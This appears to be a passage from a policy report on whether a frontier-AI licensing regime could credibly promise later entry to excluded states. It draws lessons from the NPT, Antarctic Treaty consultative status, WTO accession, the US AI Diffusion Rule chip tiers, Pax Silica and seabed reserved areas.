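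The 2010 conference produced 22 actions on disarmament. It called on the nuclear-weapon states to report in 2014 on what they had done, after which the 2015 conference would "take stock". According to the conference president's account of the discussions, a majority of parties also wanted the last phase of disarmament to have "specified timelines". They did not get them, because these conferences work by consensus. A state whose conduct is under review can therefore block the findings, and the 2015 conference ended without any agreed findings.

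Many non-nuclear states then tried to make progress without the five. In 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members. The treaty has given its supporters a clearer rule to appeal to, but so far only states without nuclear weapons of their own have joined. The next NPT review conference, in 2022, ended without agreement because Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied.

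### The conference of May 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia offered to respect its limits for another year, but the United States had not reciprocated when BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) appeared. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) notes that the two largest arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

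The parties met in New York in late April and ended on 22 May without agreement, the third conference in a row to fail. The immediate dispute was over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and also objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, decided not to put his draft to the conference, and told reporters that there had been no consensus for any one state to block.

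A state weighing up a promise can learn more from the contents of the 2026 review conference's draft outcome document than from the failure to adopt it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China accused one another over arsenals and testing, while all five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove their own specific commitments. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) compares the first draft with the last. The removed text included passages on the urgency of disarmament, criticism of the growth of arsenals, a successor to New START, and the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. That principle addressed developing countries' fear in 1995 that extending the treaty indefinitely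 would let the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals indefinitely.

States disagreed even about reporting. Elbahtimy, who followed the last day of the conference in person, writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that earlier drafts would have required the nuclear-weapon states to present reports on their own progress in open discussion in every review cycle. The final version required this only in the next cycle, in a "private plenary", and did not mention interactive discussion. Even if the conference had succeeded, the non-nuclear states would have received less than they were promised in 2000.

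### How many warheads remain

The nuclear powers have still made large cuts overall. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a page they keep up to date, estimate that the world's stock of warheads fell 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. Governments keep the exact numbers secret, but any plausible error in these estimates would still leave a large fall.

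Most of the reduction in nuclear warheads happened in the 1990s. The total still falls slightly each year, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. The number available for use is rising. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that the total fell by 144 over the latest year, while usable warheads rose by 141 to 9,745. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks arsenals, thinks new warheads will probably soon outnumber those being dismantled. Britain had planned to go down to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260.

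The timing of the cuts suggests that Article VI played a modest part at most. The number of warheads peaked sixteen years after the treaty came into force, and it fell most steeply as the Cold War ended and tens of thousands of weapons became much less useful to their owners. The United States and Russia kept the promise when they had least reason to keep the weapons, as the theory of credible promises would predict. Article VI may still have given officials who favoured cuts an argument to use at home, and the warhead totals cannot rule that out.

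### Was disarmament a price?

The NPT is usually described as a trade in which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and five agreed to work towards giving theirs up. If that description is wrong, the nuclear powers have not broken any promise, and the treaty is little evidence of whether leading states keep their word.

Christopher Ford, who had been the lead American negotiator on the NPT under George W. Bush, made the fullest case against the World Court's reading of Article VI as a duty to reach a result. After a close study of the wording and negotiating history, Ford (2007), in *Debating Disarmament*, concluded that the article requires states only to pursue negotiations, as its text says. He found the Court's stricter reading "legally ill founded". Ford (2010), in *Ford Responds to David Lowry*, applied his test to Britain, whose foreign secretary had called in 2007 for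 a new round of arms talks. Ford seemed to think this was enough to comply. His view has some merit, because no state can conclude a negotiation alone, and a duty to reach a result would put each nuclear power in breach whenever another refused to deal.

The opposite case rests largely on the treaty's drafting history. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner argued in a 2011 book that the NPT is a quid pro quo contract. Even a hostile reviewer, published by the Arms Control Association, accepted his account that the nuclear powers' first drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons, and that the articles on peaceful use and disarmament were added when non-nuclear states joined the talks. In *Misinterpreting the NPT*, Ford (2011) called the book the best legal case yet for views he considered mistaken.

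Later conduct favours the non-nuclear states' position. The document that all parties accepted in 2000 says that most states renounced nuclear weapons "in the context, inter alia, of" the nuclear powers' legally binding commitments to disarm. "In the context of" is weaker than "in exchange for", presumably by design, but it still links the renunciation to those commitments. Reif (2013) adds that the non-nuclear states would hardly have made the treaty permanent in 1995 if the nuclear powers had denied any obligation to disarm.

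On balance, the political bargain seems clear, but the legal one does not. For an excluded state, that combination is worse than an openly weak promise. Under Ford's reading, a nuclear power can keep its weapons without breaking the treaty, and no judge has the authority to rule otherwise. Suppose a licensing treaty said that the leading states would "consider applications in good faith". An applicant that had waited ten years for an answer would be convinced that they had broken the promise, but they could plausibly reply that they were still considering the application.

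### Did the unmet pledge weaken restraint?

The treaty's unfulfilled promises do not seem to have destroyed the bargain, since few states have acquired nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, forecasters thought that 20 to 25 states might soon have them. Nine do today: the five the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Scheinman (2021) found no more nuclear-armed states than there had been thirty years earlier, since South Africa had left the group and North Korea had joined it. North Korea is the only state to have joined the NPT and then built a bomb.

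The treaty's membership has kept growing, from 187 parties in 2000 to 191 now. Brazil, which abstained in the 1968 vote, joined after the 1995 extension, when non-nuclear states could no longer use renewal as leverage. Cuba, which had voted against the treaty, joined in 2002. Both seem to have seen some value in membership despite the slow progress on Article VI.

Scholars call the supposed connection between disarmament and other states' restraint "linkage". In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) identified the causal claims behind the arguments on both sides and the evidence that would test them. He concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for nonproliferation, though many other things affect governments' decisions and disarmament alone would not solve the regime's problems. He based this conclusion on the balance of arguments and did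 not measure the size of the effect.

A Belfer Center summary of Knopf's work describes two kinds of objection. Some critics deny any link between disarmament and support for nonproliferation, pointing out that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals deeply without a noticeable rise in that support. Others expect disarmament to encourage proliferation, because allies who doubt a shrinking American deterrent might want their own weapons.

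There is little statistical work on the question. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a journal issue on nuclear posture, wrote that few scholars had examined how the policies of states or institutions speed up or slow down the spread of nuclear weapons. Kroenig's 2016 article, *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and other states' behaviour on proliferation. That result seriously weakens the view that governments respond to the number of warheads, but it is less damaging to Knopf's argument, since the size of an arsenal is a poor measure of whether its owner is keeping a promise. Also, so few states have ever tried to build a bomb that a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

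Part of the disagreement comes from conflating whether a state builds nuclear weapons with whether it helps enforce the rules, for example by accepting tougher inspections or backing action against a violator. The unmet pledge seems to have mattered little to whether states built weapons. A bipartisan American commission made roughly this distinction in a 2009 report that Reif quotes. It doubted that unilateral American cuts would sway North Korea or Iran, but warned that other nations might not "support nonproliferation efforts" if the nuclear powers took no further steps.

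The 2026 conference may be an example. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers they were wrong to assume that others would keep their obligations regardless. The American delegate complained that other parties had bowed to Iran's demands. But the United States and Israel had recently bombed Iran, which gave governments another reason not to side with Washington, so it is unclear from this episode how much the disarmament record contributed.

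Observers disagree about how much the failed conferences matter. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) argues that the failures do not amount to collapse, since the legal commitments stand and no other forum brings all these states together. Elbahtimy calls a similar argument "self-soothing", because a treaty depends on governments' continued willingness to invest in it. Both could be right on different timescales. The 1968 obligations have survived for decades despite very little disarmament, but this does not show that they would survive another buildup.

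Scheinman lists several explanations from the literature for why restraint has lasted, including a widely shared norm with rules to uphold it, cooperation between the major powers, and American security guarantees, which give allies a substitute for a bomb of their own. A state without nuclear weapons is also safer if its neighbours have none, whatever the five recognised nuclear powers do. The non-nuclear states exchanged promises with one another as well as with the nuclear powers, and they have mostly kept their promises to one another.

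A licensing regime could not count on all of this. Excluded states would benefit from one another's exclusion to the extent that they thought frontier AI was dangerous, and reliable access to someone else's models might make some of them less inclined to build their own, as security guarantees did for Japan and West Germany with nuclear weapons. But the NPT let its non-nuclear members have reactors and required them to give up only weapons. A state that gave up frontier AI would forgo an economic technology as well as a military one, so it would need more in return and would notice sooner if the benefits did not arrive.

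### How far the comparison holds

The NPT made no promise that a state could qualify later. Its test for nuclear-weapon status is highly objective, but it is a date in the past, so no other state can ever meet it. The treaty does contain the other two promises an unequal regime can make, that the leading states will disarm and that everyone will share the peaceful benefits. It is therefore evidence of how leading states treat open-ended pledges in general, but little direct evidence of how they would treat an application for entry.

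India is the closest example of late entry, and its history is discouraging for states that wait. In 1995 the parties agreed that a buyer must put all its nuclear activities under inspection and renounce nuclear weapons. India did neither, yet after an American initiative in 2005, many suppliers waived the condition for it, as Kimball and Rydell note. India remained outside the legal category of nuclear-weapon states, but it gained civil nuclear trade without giving up its weapons. Governments that had followed the rules could see that a country had benefited despite ignoring them.

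Admission would in one respect be an easier promise to keep than disarmament. Nuclear powers have to disarm together or nearly so, and each can blame the others for the delay. In 2026 China's delegate accused an unnamed country, clearly the United States, of trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, while the American delegate stressed that all five shared the duty. A licensing body could admit a single applicant without waiting for all the leading states to reach a settlement. But admission, unlike disarmament, creates a new competitor, and the leading states might well mind that more than having fewer warheads.

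Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear model altogether for three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most politically important use of nuclear fission is in weapons. Second, nuclear bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, scarce materials that suppliers can withhold, and AI has no real equivalent. Third, a state either has the bomb or does not, and even an old, crude one transforms its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely available technologies.

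The reason about scarce inputs is probably the weakest of these. Belfield counted suppliers and found advanced chips easier to control than sensitive nuclear goods, because so few firms make them. Horowitz and Kahn reply that this concentration is temporary, that smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. They accept that export controls cause delay. If they are right that the controls do no more than that, a pathway to qualification would have to open before the controls stopped working, because afterwards an excluded state would have no need to apply.

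Their point about gradual value is harder to answer. They concede that superintelligence might be an exception because it could give its creator a lasting advantage, and the halt that Scher and colleagues propose is meant to address that danger. A nuclear explosion is a single event that foreign instruments can detect, so the drafters of the NPT could divide states by whether they had set one off before a given date. Frontier AI short of superintelligence has no such event, and any threshold set in FLOP will shift over time. But partial access to AI is worth having, so a promise of access can be delivered in stages. The leading states could also deliver the early stages, stop there, and point to how much they had already given, as the nuclear powers have done at one review conference after another.

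## Objective criteria for entry

The NPT's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states is easy to check, but no latecomer can meet it. To make later entry to an AI licensing regime credible, a criterion should be nearly as easy to check, and an excluded state should be able to meet it through its own work.

A criterion needs four properties to be objective in a way that helps applicants. First, the regime publishes it before anyone applies, so governments know what to spend money on. Second, a third party such as an auditor can check whether an applicant meets it, regardless of the auditor's opinion of that applicant. This exposes unjustified refusals and so discourages them. Third, the applicant is able to meet it. Fourth, it is stable, so a government that starts work now will face the same standard when it finishes, or one that has changed predictably.

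Even criteria with all four properties do little for an applicant unless the regime also commits to admitting any state that meets them. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, for instance, a certified state might still go without chips.

### Seven candidate criteria

A regime could set at least seven kinds of conditions for entry. It could publish nearly all of them in advance, so the table leaves out that property and covers the other three.

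| Criterion | Can a third party check it? | Can an excluded state meet it? | Is it stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip accounting | Yes, by counting | Yes, if sellers share their records | Mostly; new chips need adding |
| Security of model weights | Safeguards yes, real strength only partly | Yes, at a cost | No, because attackers improve |
| Incident reporting | The legal duty yes, honesty partly | Yes | Yes |
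| A competent regulator | Powers and staff yes, competence hardly | Partly; it has no frontier developers to supervise | Yes |
| Safety evaluations | Yes, with a fixed pass mark | Only once it has a model to test | No, because tests wear out |
| Political alignment | No | Depends on others' opinion | No |

Acceptance of inspections is the best criterion for entry. It is clear whether a government has signed the agreement and let inspectors into its data centres, and a country can do both without an AI industry. The inspectors might see commercial secrets, and perhaps military ones, but a government can weigh that risk before it applies.

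Chip accounting works nearly as well, because chips are physical objects and few firms make them. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation of January 2025, contained a small version of it. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, companies using one exception for chip manufacturing had to count the chips entering and leaving each facility at least every six months. However, a national register would miss smuggled chips, and a government would need sales records from Nvidia and other suppliers to find the gaps. Even this criterion therefore depends a little on help from the states the applicant wants to join.

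Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. The Diffusion Rule made security a condition of larger chip allowances. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the US Commerce Department bureau that wrote the rule, lists some of the requirements, including FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and conditions on staff, suppliers and ownership. Auditors can confirm that such safeguards exist, but it is much harder to show that they would keep out a hostile intelligence service. The requirements also have to become stricter as attackers improve, and the US government can revise FedRAMP without consulting applicants such as Kenya or Brazil.

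A country can easily write a duty to report incidents into law, and outsiders can easily check that it has. But the number of reports is a poor measure, because a country that reports nothing may be safe or may be hiding its accidents. Inspectors would learn more by comparing a sample of developers' logs with the reports the regulator received.

An outsider can check that a regulator has money, qualified staff, and the power to enter a data centre and stop a training run. They would have to judge whether it would use that power against the country's most important company. The "capacity to reliably enforce" in Trager and colleagues' proposal leaves a lot of room for that judgement, particularly when a regulator has never supervised a frontier developer. Such a regulator could build a record by regulating smaller models, if the regime announced in advance how long that record had to be.

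Safety evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly. If the regime publishes the questions, developers can train their models to pass. Open-weight models lag behind the leading models by more time on private tests than on public ones, which suggests how much public tests can inflate scores. A regime could publish the subjects, the method and the pass mark, keep the questions secret, and give the same tests to the leading states' models. But a state can submit a frontier model for testing only after being allowed to train one, so evaluations are a poor condition for admitting a state, though a sensible one for releasing a model.

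Political alignment is the worst of the seven criteria, and it may be the one that leading states care about most. A government cannot meet it by its own efforts, because alignment is judged by another government, whose opinion can change with one election. Leading states could replace part of it with requirements that a third party can check, such as a ban on passing chips to listed countries. If they leave it unwritten, they will probably still apply it by raising doubts about the applicant's security or its regulator.

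### Standards that rise and standards that need a licence

A criterion that looks fair when published can still keep applicants out if the regime keeps raising it. Suppose a regime requires ten security measures, and an applicant has four and can add three per year. If the list stays fixed, the applicant qualifies in two years. If the list grows by two measures per year, the applicant needs six years, and if it grows by three, the applicant never qualifies. In general, a state that is *G* measures short and adds *a* measures per year, while the list grows by *s* per year, qualifies after *G*/(*a* − *s*) years, provided that *a* is larger than *s*.

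Entry requirements can keep rising out of an applicant's reach even if the leading states do not intend to exclude anyone. A phrase like "current best practice" ties the standard to whatever the best-funded laboratories are doing, and they will keep improving for legitimate reasons. One remedy is to judge each application by the standard in force when it was filed. Another is to apply every new requirement to existing licensees and applicants on the same date, so that raising the standard also burdens the leading states.

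A requirement for prior frontier experience is more clearly impossible for excluded states to meet. They would need a licence to host a frontier training run, but could not get a licence without having already supervised such a run safely. The regime could instead accept a record of training below the threshold, time that the applicant's engineers and inspectors had spent on a licensed state's project, or a first run under joint supervision. The last two need a licensed state to cooperate, so the regime would have to oblige at least one to do so.

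In less obvious versions of this trap, entry depends on facts that an applicant cannot change. Under the Diffusion Rule, for example, the most generous company authorisation was open only to firms headquartered in a favoured country. An Indian company would have been ineligible however secure its data centres were.

### A vote in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has an entry test much like a licensing criterion. Any UN member may join the treaty, but only "consultative parties" take part in decisions. The twelve original signatories have that status automatically. To gain it, a state that joined later must show its interest in Antarctica through "substantial scientific research activity" there, such as by setting up a station or sending an expedition (Article IX(2)). Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, counts 58 parties, 29 of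 which have consultative status (the original twelve and seventeen later entrants).

A state that joins the Antarctic Treaty can gain a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica. Applicants can meet this test because they may do research there before they have a vote. An AI licensing regime would lack that advantage, since applicants would need a licence for the activity that proves their competence. Since 1998, applicants for a vote under the Antarctic Treaty must also have accepted its environmental protocol, which anyone can verify. But the existing voting members, called consultative parties, must agree by consensus that an applicant's research is substantial, so any one of them can block the application.

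Governments have argued about what that agreement means since 1977, when Poland became the first applicant. *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process* (Shibata, 2024) explains that Britain thought the existing members would be admitting Poland, while the United States thought they would only be acknowledging that it had met the conditions. Under the American view, which prevailed, a qualifying state has a legal right to the status, but the members still had to agree that it had qualified. The distinction had little practical effect while the members were on reasonable terms.

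Belarus applied for consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty in 2019, and Canada applied in 2021. According to Diplomatic Courier, Belarus has a seasonal research station and has sent seventeen expeditions, so it seems to satisfy both of the treaty's examples of substantial research. Ukraine, a consultative party, opposed Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with Belarusian support. The director of Ukraine's Antarctic centre argues in Research Professional News' *Belarussian anger after Ukraine says supporting Russian invasion is incompatible* that a state that supports aggression against a consultative party cannot become one. Canada has no dedicated infrastructure in Antarctica, and Russia and China questioned whether its research was substantial enough.

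According to the official report of the 2024 meeting, which Shibata quotes, many parties objected to Belarus because of "current political circumstances", while others doubted the quality of its science and the diversity of its programme. Some parties noted that Canada had reported few national activities. The word "substantial" is so vague that Canada's opponents could look at stations and logistics, and Belarus's at quality and international cooperation, without anyone being able to prove either group wrong. Shibata also objects that applicants are treated unfairly compared with existing members. Russia, as an original signatory, keeps its vote whatever it does, while Belarus cannot get one partly because it helped Russia.

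The parties met again in Hiroshima in May 2026, when Türkiye was also applying. Japan, the host, encouraged them to judge each application on its merits. Odessa Journal reports that India argued for admitting every applicant or none. The Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* suggests that Türkiye came close to being admitted in private negotiations, but the meeting admitted nobody. Ferrada notes that members now also seem to consider whether an applicant has a stable national programme, visible publications and a record of cooperation. None of these is a formal requirement, so an applicant cannot know how much is enough.

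Seventeen states have gained entry through the Antarctic procedure, a much better record of late entry than the nuclear treaty's. A vague criterion can work for a long time if the existing members are on good terms. But a licensing regime led by the United States and China would begin with tensions similar to those that have stopped the Antarctic procedure from working.

### Joining the World Trade Organization

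The founding agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) contains no entry test. Under Article XII, a state may join "on terms to be agreed" between it and the WTO, and the article sets no limits on those terms. An applicant learns the terms through negotiation. It answers questions about its laws from a working party of members and bargains separately with each member that wants better access to its market.

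Joining the WTO often takes a decade or more. Kyrgyzstan joined in under three years in the 1990s, but China took fifteen and Russia nineteen. In March 2026, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia*, the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said that 22 economies were still negotiating, some after decades, and called the process "arduous".

A wait that long would make the promise of an AI licence ineffective. In the earlier example, a licence that took ten years to arrive would be worth only 35 today, less than the outside option of 40, so the state would do better not to wait even if it were certain of getting in.

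Later applicants have also had to do more than earlier ones. WTO (2015) figures show that Bulgaria took on 22 specific obligations when it joined in 1996, while Kazakhstan took on 118 in negotiations that finished in 2015. Countries that joined before 2000 enacted an average of 81 pieces of legislation, compared with close to 300 for those that joined from 2012. Some of this increase may be because several later applicants had large state sectors to reform. Still, demands that go beyond what existing members accepted, known as "WTO-plus", are common, and a member risks little by making one when the rules set no upper limit.

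Ethiopia has been negotiating to join the WTO for about two decades. Addis Fortune's *Ethiopia's WTO Accession Enters Final Stretch After Two Decades Drift* reports that before one recent session, Ethiopia submitted 50 more legislative documents, bringing the total to 398, and answered over 200 technical questions on top of 290 earlier ones. Eighteen members wanted better access to its market, and it held talks with fourteen of them. Ethiopia had hoped to join by March 2026 but had not done so when that month's ministerial conference met.

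WTO members have tried to make the terms of accession more predictable for the poorest applicants. In 2002 they agreed to exercise restraint in what they asked of these countries, and in 2012 the WTO added numerical benchmarks to that promise. The 2012 guidelines also include transition periods and transparency in the negotiations, according to USTR's *Accessions of Least Developed Countries*. *Are there different rules for least-developed countries in a rule-based system?* (Smidt, 2015), a chapter by a Danish diplomat, calls the guidelines "new and improved".

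The benchmarks were stricter than what the poorest existing members had accepted. In trade law a "bound" tariff is a ceiling that a country promises not to exceed, so a lower one leaves it less freedom. The South Centre (2013), a think tank of developing countries, compared the figures:

| | Poorest existing members, average | 2012 benchmark for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Average ceiling on farm tariffs | 76.1% | 50% |
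| Share of industrial products with a ceiling | 51.6% | 95% |
| Average ceiling on industrial tariffs | 42.9% | 35% |

Just before the vote, Reid Smith (2012) had warned of this in *Guidelines for LDC accession may not really benefit LDCs*, and thought the terms might in some respects be harder than those of some rich countries.

It is hard to tell whether the benchmarks helped. Seven of the poorest countries joined between the benchmarks' adoption in 2012 and the end of 2024 (Vanuatu, Laos, Yemen, Liberia, Afghanistan, Comoros and Timor-Leste), but some had already been negotiating for years and might have got in anyway. A benchmark at least gives an applicant a number to cite when a member asks for too much. But it does not seem to have limited what Ethiopia conceded. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Ethiopia Aims to Conclude WTO Accession Talks by March 2026*, Ethiopia said in 2025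 that it had offered farm tariff ceilings below the benchmark, a larger concession than the guidelines called for. An AI regime that published a minimum standard and then negotiated upwards would produce the same result. To be useful, the published standard would have to be the most that members could demand.

### The American chip tiers of 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule is probably the closest any government has come to publishing criteria for access to AI hardware. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. It required a US licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and sorted countries into three tiers that determined how easily their buyers could obtain a licence or an exemption.

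The top tier contained the United States and eighteen partners, including Japan, Germany, Canada and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence after certifying how they would use them. The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Commerce Department would refuse their licence applications by default. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Israel and Singapore, were in the middle tier.

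Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance", or about 50,000 high-end chips. The department would presume approval until a country had used up its quota, and then refuse. A government could double the quota to about 100,000 chips by giving the United States certain assurances.

At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, fifty thousand Nvidia H100s working together could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three weeks, though in practice a run would take longer. Perkins Coie puts 10²⁶ FLOP at roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time. A middle-tier country could therefore have hosted a frontier training run if a single project had received all fifty thousand chips. But the rule also controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, unless anyone could download them. This control extended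 to models that foreigners had trained on American-controlled chips. A Brazilian company with such a model might have needed the US government's permission to transfer the weights to another company in Brazil.

Companies could obtain chips outside the country quotas by qualifying individually. A company from the top or middle tier could apply for its own allowance in a particular country, but had to meet the security requirements, accept audits and reporting, and disclose any dealings with governments or militaries in the bottom tier. Companies from the top tier could apply for a broader authorisation with no fixed ceiling, but could place no more than 7% of their computing power in any one middle-tier country. An American cloud company with a million high-end chips could therefore place 70,000 in one such country, more than that country's entire basic quota. For many middle-tier countries,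 hosting a foreign company's chips would have been the easiest way to get a large number of them.

The security conditions and quotas do fairly well on the tests of objectivity, because BIS published them and set up a dashboard showing how much of its quota each country had used. The tiers do badly, because they were lists of named countries, and Perkins Coie's detailed account mentions no test by which a middle-tier country could move up. BIS described the rule as a three-year roadmap but declined to set quotas for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the industry were all changing.

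The rule did not last long enough for anyone to use the pathway. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 for some security measures, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before the first deadline. The rule had put India in the middle tier (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A government that had spent the spring negotiating assurances would have lost the allowance it was working towards. This might not have mattered much to that government, because the quota was removed too. But published criteria are worth little when the state that publishes them can withdraw them alone.

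### Pax Silica and its unwritten test

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Members sign a non-binding declaration, which gives them neither licences nor guaranteed chips. Pax Silica is therefore only loosely comparable to a licensing regime, but it shows how the leading AI state chooses partners when it has published no entry criteria.

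Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, set entry criteria or explain how to apply. *Pax Silica*, an early assessment by the Washington think tank CEPA, found that the criteria "remain unclear" and inferred from the membership that alignment with American foreign policy counted for more than industrial strength. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* concludes instead that membership seems geared towards what countries can contribute. Both readings are guesses based on the list of members, and an applicant would have to guess the same way.

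Pax Silica's membership changed quickly. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) names seven founders, including Israel and Singapore, which had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier eleven months earlier. Canada had been in the top tier but was still outside the group after the June 2026 summit, when Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* described critics' complaints about inconsistent membership. Germany and the Netherlands, whose absence CEPA had criticised, were members by then, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Kazakhstan was also a member, and it joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization the following month.

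No public account explains which condition India failed in December 2025 and met two months later, when it was admitted. The founders left India out that December, which concerned some Indians, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In January 2026 the US ambassador announced that India would receive an invitation, and it signed at the end of its AI summit in February. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that by November India was one of ten governments to sign a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The signatories proposed five working groups but left open how they would carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026).

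Pax Silica grew from seven members to 25 in eight months, while the Antarctic Treaty meeting admitted no one and Ethiopia was still submitting documents for its WTO accession. Vague criteria are evidently no obstacle when the leading state wants more members, and they may even speed up admission because candidates don't have to prove anything. But a late entrant to a licensing regime needs protection when the leading state would rather not admit it, and unwritten criteria give it no basis for an appeal.

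Membership was also easy to grant because it gave members few definite rights. In June 2026, the month of the second summit, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", which included the citizens of every other Pax Silica country.

### Gaming and going out of date

The best argument against fixed criteria is that nobody can write them well enough. BIS made a version of this argument when it declined to set quotas for later years. A fixed FLOP threshold that is sensible today would miss a growing number of dangerous systems as algorithms improved. A regime that promised to admit every state meeting an old standard might have to license one it had good reason to think unsafe.

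Applicants can also meet a criterion as written while defeating its purpose. The Diffusion Rule let a buyer outside the bottom tier receive about 1,700 high-end chips a year without a licence. Thirty shell companies could together have bought about 51,000, as many as a whole country's quota. A government might set up a regulator with the required number of inspectors but prevent them from carrying out inspections.

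Drafters can deal with some of this. The Diffusion Rule treated companies according to where their ultimate parent was headquartered, so a Chinese firm gained nothing by opening a subsidiary in Malaysia. It also covered closed models built by giving an open-weight model enough further training. But each such provision makes the rules longer. Perkins Coie called the Diffusion Rule's provisions "arguably the most complex export controls and license exceptions ever promulgated by BIS", and complexity favours applicants with many lawyers. A regime could rely instead on unannounced inspections and practical trials, which a sham regulator would find harder to pass than a count of its staff. In these trials, the regulator would have to halt a real training run, or a hired team would try to steal the weights.

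A criterion can remain stable without going out of date if it uses a formula instead of a fixed number. The Diffusion Rule, for example, exempted any closed model that had used less computation than it took to match the best open-weight model, so the boundary would have risen as open models improved. A licensing regime could lower its threshold each year in line with a published measure of algorithmic progress, and applicants could plan for that. It could also tighten security requirements after a fixed period of notice and require the leading states to comply by the same date. An applicant would then have some reason to think that a new requirement was about safety, because its competitors would have to meet it too.

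Officials with discretion can give way to commercial pressure as well as respond to new dangers. CEPA notes that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China for a 25% fee while asking its partners to coordinate their export controls. The technology analyst Pablo Chavez summed this up as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington". Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a discretionary decision responds to commercial pressure or to a new danger.

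None of these replies covers a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria. If such a danger appeared, the regime could withdraw a licence, but a state that had already trained a frontier model would keep the weights and the people who knew how to make them. Some power to suspend admissions therefore seems reasonable. It would be easier to accept if the regime had to give its reasons and also halt comparable training in the leading states during a suspension, since those states would then want the suspension to end as much as the applicants did.

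## Shares held for latecomers from the start

Even with objective entry criteria, an excluded state must wait for a decision that the leading states can delay or withdraw. The alternative is to give it something at signature that it can use or own later. In the earlier example of a licence worth 100, the state needed a 0.68 probability that the promise would be kept, but only 0.24 if it received 30 at once. That lower figure holds only if what it receives is really worth 30.

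A regime can give latecomers a reserved quota, a share in a co-owned project or a claim on income. A reserved quota is a right to a set amount of something scarce, such as chips, but the holder has to find the money and skill to use it. Members of a co-owned project hold shares in one enterprise and receive its output and a vote, though they may never learn to run it. A claim on income requires no skill from the holder, but it pays nothing until there is income to share.

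The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea used all three for mining the deep seabed. In the 1970s a few industrial countries seemed close to being able to collect nodules, metal-rich lumps on the ocean floor several kilometres down. Developing countries feared that the best sites would be gone by the time they could mine too.

### Half of every mining claim

The Convention declares the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind, and it created the International Seabed Authority to control mining there. Under the reserved-area system described in a policy brief from the International Seabed Authority (2024), a developed state that wants to explore for nodules applies for an area of up to 150,000 km², large and rich enough for two mines. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and submits survey data to support the estimate. An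 expert commission checks the data and recommends which part the applicant should get. The Authority's council approves the recommendation unless a large majority objects. The other part goes into a "site bank" for developing countries and the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority is meant to run.

The applicant doesn't know which part it will keep, so it has a reason to divide the area fairly. It also pays for surveying both parts. The survey data are the weak point. Some applicants took samples 10 to 15 km apart and others up to 100 km apart, and they used different methods to photograph the seabed and analyse the nodules. The Authority concluded that the data were not good enough to classify the deposits by mining standards, so nobody can be sure that the two parts were equal.

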